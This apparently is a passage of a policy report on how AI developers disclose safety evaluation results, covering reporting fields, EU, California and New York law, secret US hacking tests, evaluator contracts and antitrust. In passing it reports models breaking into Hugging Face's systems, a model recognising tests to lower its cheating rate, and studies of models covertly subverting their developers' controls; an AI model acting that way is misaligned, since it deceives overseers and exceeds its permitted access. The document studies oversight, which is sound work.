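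A short list of compulsory fields would deal with omissions more directly. The best candidates are facts that the developer already has, that reveal nothing hazardous, and that can change the meaning of a score:

- the exact model version, and whether it is the one on release
- which safeguards were on
- the number of items, runs and attempts
- the token limit and the tools
- the grader, and how often it agreed with people
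- a margin of error and a comparison score

Developers could fill in these fields for almost any capability test, so there is little reason to wait for scientific agreement. Waiting is easier to justify for thresholds and conclusions about risk, because researchers still disagree about what a given score implies. For those, a template could require an explanation without prescribing its form. NIST's draft on documenting models and datasets describes a similar trade-off between making documents informative and keeping them manageable and up to date.

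### Whether any standard has changed what developers publish

Voluntary documentation has a mixed record. Researchers first proposed model cards, and McCaslin and colleagues describe them as the most widely adopted format of their kind. But the comparison of the three reports shows that adopting the format has not ensured much consistency in content. The many blank fields in the public registries are weaker evidence of the same problem, since developers may have published some of those details elsewhere.

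Reporting standards have spread further where someone could enforce them. Machine-learning conferences widely use reproducibility checklists, which require authors to describe their models, data and code before they can present a paper. Companies can publish model reports whenever they like, without an editor who can require changes.

There is no good evidence yet that STREAM or any of the official guidance has changed what developers publish. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but that trend had begun before STREAM existed. Someone could grade the same three companies' 2026 reports by the same rules and compare the scores with Reed and colleagues' grades to see how much they have changed.

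A rise in scores alone would not show that STREAM was responsible, because companies might have improved anyway. Hacking evaluations could serve as a comparison, since STREAM doesn't cover them but most of its questions would apply to them. Suppose the biology sections rose from 45% to 65% of the available points, and the hacking sections from 45% to 60%. Most of the improvement would then be part of a general trend, and perhaps 5 of the 20 percentage points would be due to STREAM. That estimate might be too low if companies had also applied STREAM's ideas to their hacking sections. The graders should have had no part in writing the standard, and they should publish how often they agreed with one another.

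## Law, contracts and independent evaluators: who has to share results

A developer that publishes a detailed safety result takes on most of the work and risk. Its staff have to write the report and remove anything hazardous, and journalists, rivals and lawyers can quote a bad score. Most of the benefit goes to others, because researchers can check the test and competitors can look for the same problem in their own models.

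Publishing more results can also make a developer look worse. Suppose Model X and Model Y are equally safe, and each safety test of either has an independent 10% chance of a worrying result. If Lab A publishes 30 tests of Model X and Lab B publishes 5 tests of Model Y, the chance of reporting no worrying results is about 4% (0.9³⁰) for Lab A and 59% (0.9⁵) for Lab B. A reader who counts worrying results will probably think Model Y is safer. Dividing by the number of tests would correct this, unless Lab B also ran 30 tests and published only the best five.

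In economic theory, this problem can solve itself if readers know which tests a developer ran, understand the results, and assume that developers who stay silent have bad results. The developers with the best results will publish, then those with average results, until only the worst stay silent. With safety evaluations, readers often can neither find out which tests were run nor understand the results. When Reed and colleagues graded model reports against STREAM, Google got a low score, while companies that had published almost nothing about biology got no score.

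### What the EU requires

A law that made every developer report the same things would remove the disadvantage of being open. The EU's AI Act partly does this. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but doesn't specify which. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

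Appendix 3 of that chapter asks for evaluations with three qualities:

- **Internal validity** means that the score reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in the method. Pythia's score of zero, the result of a software fault, would fail.
- **External validity** means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A low cheating rate from a model that recognises tests might fail.
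- **Reproducibility** means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. It describes only in general terms how much access and time evaluators need. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, has held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop report.

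Developers send the AI Office a full model report, normally before release. It contains the evaluation results, any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 10% of a test's items were faulty, five samples would include a faulty one only about 40% of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more. Developers publish a summary, without the sensitive details, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk. A result can therefore count as reproducible under the Code even if the public never gets the information needed to reproduce it.

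The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can also demand documents, but it must protect trade secrets, so these powers give officials more information than they give outside researchers.

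### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

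A summary can leave out a lot. Lab A could probably comply by stating that Model X scored below experts on a virology test, without giving the 42% or the number of attempts. The law is stricter about redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

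In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and the amended law instead follows California's disclosure rules, which require much less.

| | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) |
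|---|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | A full model report, with sample outputs and outside evaluators' reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| What the public receives | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Much the same as in California |
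| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Common format for safety results | None | None | None |

The EU Code's standard form covers matters such as a model's architecture and training data, but not its safety scores. A developer can obey all three sets of rules and still publish results that software cannot compare with another developer's.

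### The unpublished federal framework

The US has no equivalent law, but its government has set up voluntary tests of models' hacking ability under an executive order signed on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how they work. The order provides for a classified set of benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standards and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

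The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its framework for testing AI models. Participation is voluntary for companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wang (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the start date (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

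The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the group received 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, and planned to continue the case. There is no sign that the government has published the framework since. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies that had read the framework were mainly large ones, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Small developers therefore can't prepare for the tests as well as large ones can.

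It makes sense to classify the hacking tasks, but not the whole framework. Under the FAIR principles, the government could keep the tasks classified and still publish which abilities it tests, how many tasks there are and the rules for handling results.

Six companies also signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes independent audits as central to the accord's four points. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. These pledges are voluntary too, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors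 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the audits themselves have no deadline. The published list of deadlines also does not cover releasing the auditors' findings.

This may change, because California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### What evaluators' contracts allow

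Where no law gives them access, outside evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they evaluate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR didn't need permission to assess because anyone can download their weights.

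What an evaluator can find depends on when it gets access to a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

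In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in some detail:

| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
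|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months, with a team of six |
| Question | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Access | A few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw reasoning; selected evaluations and many transcripts | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and staff |
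| OpenAI's review before publication | It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No results on internal-only models | Nothing based on conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

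The Transluce terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and most of the Apollo terms come from OpenAI and Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both evaluators can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove the evidence. Readers might then learn that an alignment test is unreliable without seeing any transcripts that show why. Both evaluators can state publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research calls its version of this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

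The rule that bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in the table. A model can cause harm inside a company before any customer uses it, and the public would not learn what Transluce had found. Transluce will still give its complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management.

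METR accepted a similar limit in a wider study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Several companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they monitor them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public details it could disclose. This control may have persuaded them to share more, but readers can't tell how the approved details differ from the rest.

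Evaluators and labs can disagree about access even after signing an agreement. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at another group, Nightingale, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Outsiders could judge the dispute more easily if both sides published the contract's clause on scope.

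Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but he thinks they fall well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have a stronger position in negotiations if they all ask for the same terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard for this purpose, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, describes how it follows each part:

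| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access | It tests versions close to the one on release, asks for another without safeguards, and states publicly if its access was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | It sometimes lets companies cover its costs, discloses this, and never accepts funding that depends on the results |
| Control of the analysis | It chooses the methods and writes its own public report |
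| Transparency | It lists the tests, scaffolds, tools, settings, results and length of access |
| Sensitive information | It removes hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether this affects the conclusions |

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context.

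SecureBio also protects its tests by giving developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train a model to do better on particular questions. But without item-level results, a developer can't calculate the paired standard error between two models or find a faulty question. SecureBio could partly solve this problem by giving the item-level results to another independent evaluator.

Critics doubt that the AEF-1 standard guarantees independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also objects that the standard can't address evaluators' hope of future access. An evaluator may worry that a company won't invite it back after a harsh report, even if nobody says so.

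The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter on some of these points. It rules out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. It also calls for each company to take in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. An evaluator hoping for future access would then have somewhat less reason to leave out a serious problem, because another evaluator might report it.

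Funding for evaluators is harder to fix. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, although the companies provide access and computing. That leaves evaluators dependent on donors, and Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company for income, but they would still depend on the industry.

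### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on what a company's staff tell them, and the limits on those conversations can be unclear. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

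The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

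The public accounts don't include the messages or the policies, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. The case may still make other employees hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. California's law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. A contract could reduce the uncertainty by listing what staff may discuss with the evaluator and naming someone to decide doubtful cases quickly.

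### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator could spend months inside a company without producing anything readers can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title and discusses how to make the results of the promised access useful.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report the results publicly. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design. One of its four claims is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, whereas no finding could clearly disprove the claim that a model is "generally well aligned". Claims are also easier to record than long reports, since a registry could store each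 one with the evidence, the evaluator's verdict and anything the evaluator couldn't check.

Developers would first have to write such claims. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't normally make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She therefore worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Her objection is strongest for alignment. For capabilities, Lab A could already claim that Model X scores below virologists on a named test with up to ten attempts, and an evaluator could check that in a few days.

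The Federation of American Scientists makes two proposals for the federal tests. The first responds to the fact that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors, while government agencies kept the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the government, because they depend on the Department of Defense and already work with the agencies whose standards they would check.

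The second proposal would have NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models. Firms could then find out whether they qualify and challenge a refusal. Neither proposal would make test results public, but the first would have someone other than the NSA examine the test.

### Whether antitrust law prevents sharing

Labs sometimes cite antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, as a reason to be cautious about collaborating on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI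 and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Their complaint does not concern the exchange of test results.

The risk depends mainly on what the companies share:

| What laboratories share | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Published scores and methods | Very low, because customers and rivals see the same information |
| Private technical details of a weakness and its fix | Low, if they share nothing commercial |
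| Scores for unreleased models, with release dates | Higher, because they reveal product plans |
| A joint decision to delay or withhold models | Highest, because it reduces what customers can buy |

In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, as long as they designed the arrangement properly. This is a useful precedent for AI safety test results, which are a similar kind of information. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found, without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

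Antitrust law is a weak excuse for keeping finished results secret, because a laboratory can publish them or send them to a government institute without making an agreement with a competitor. Uncertainty about the law may still make company lawyers cautious. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.
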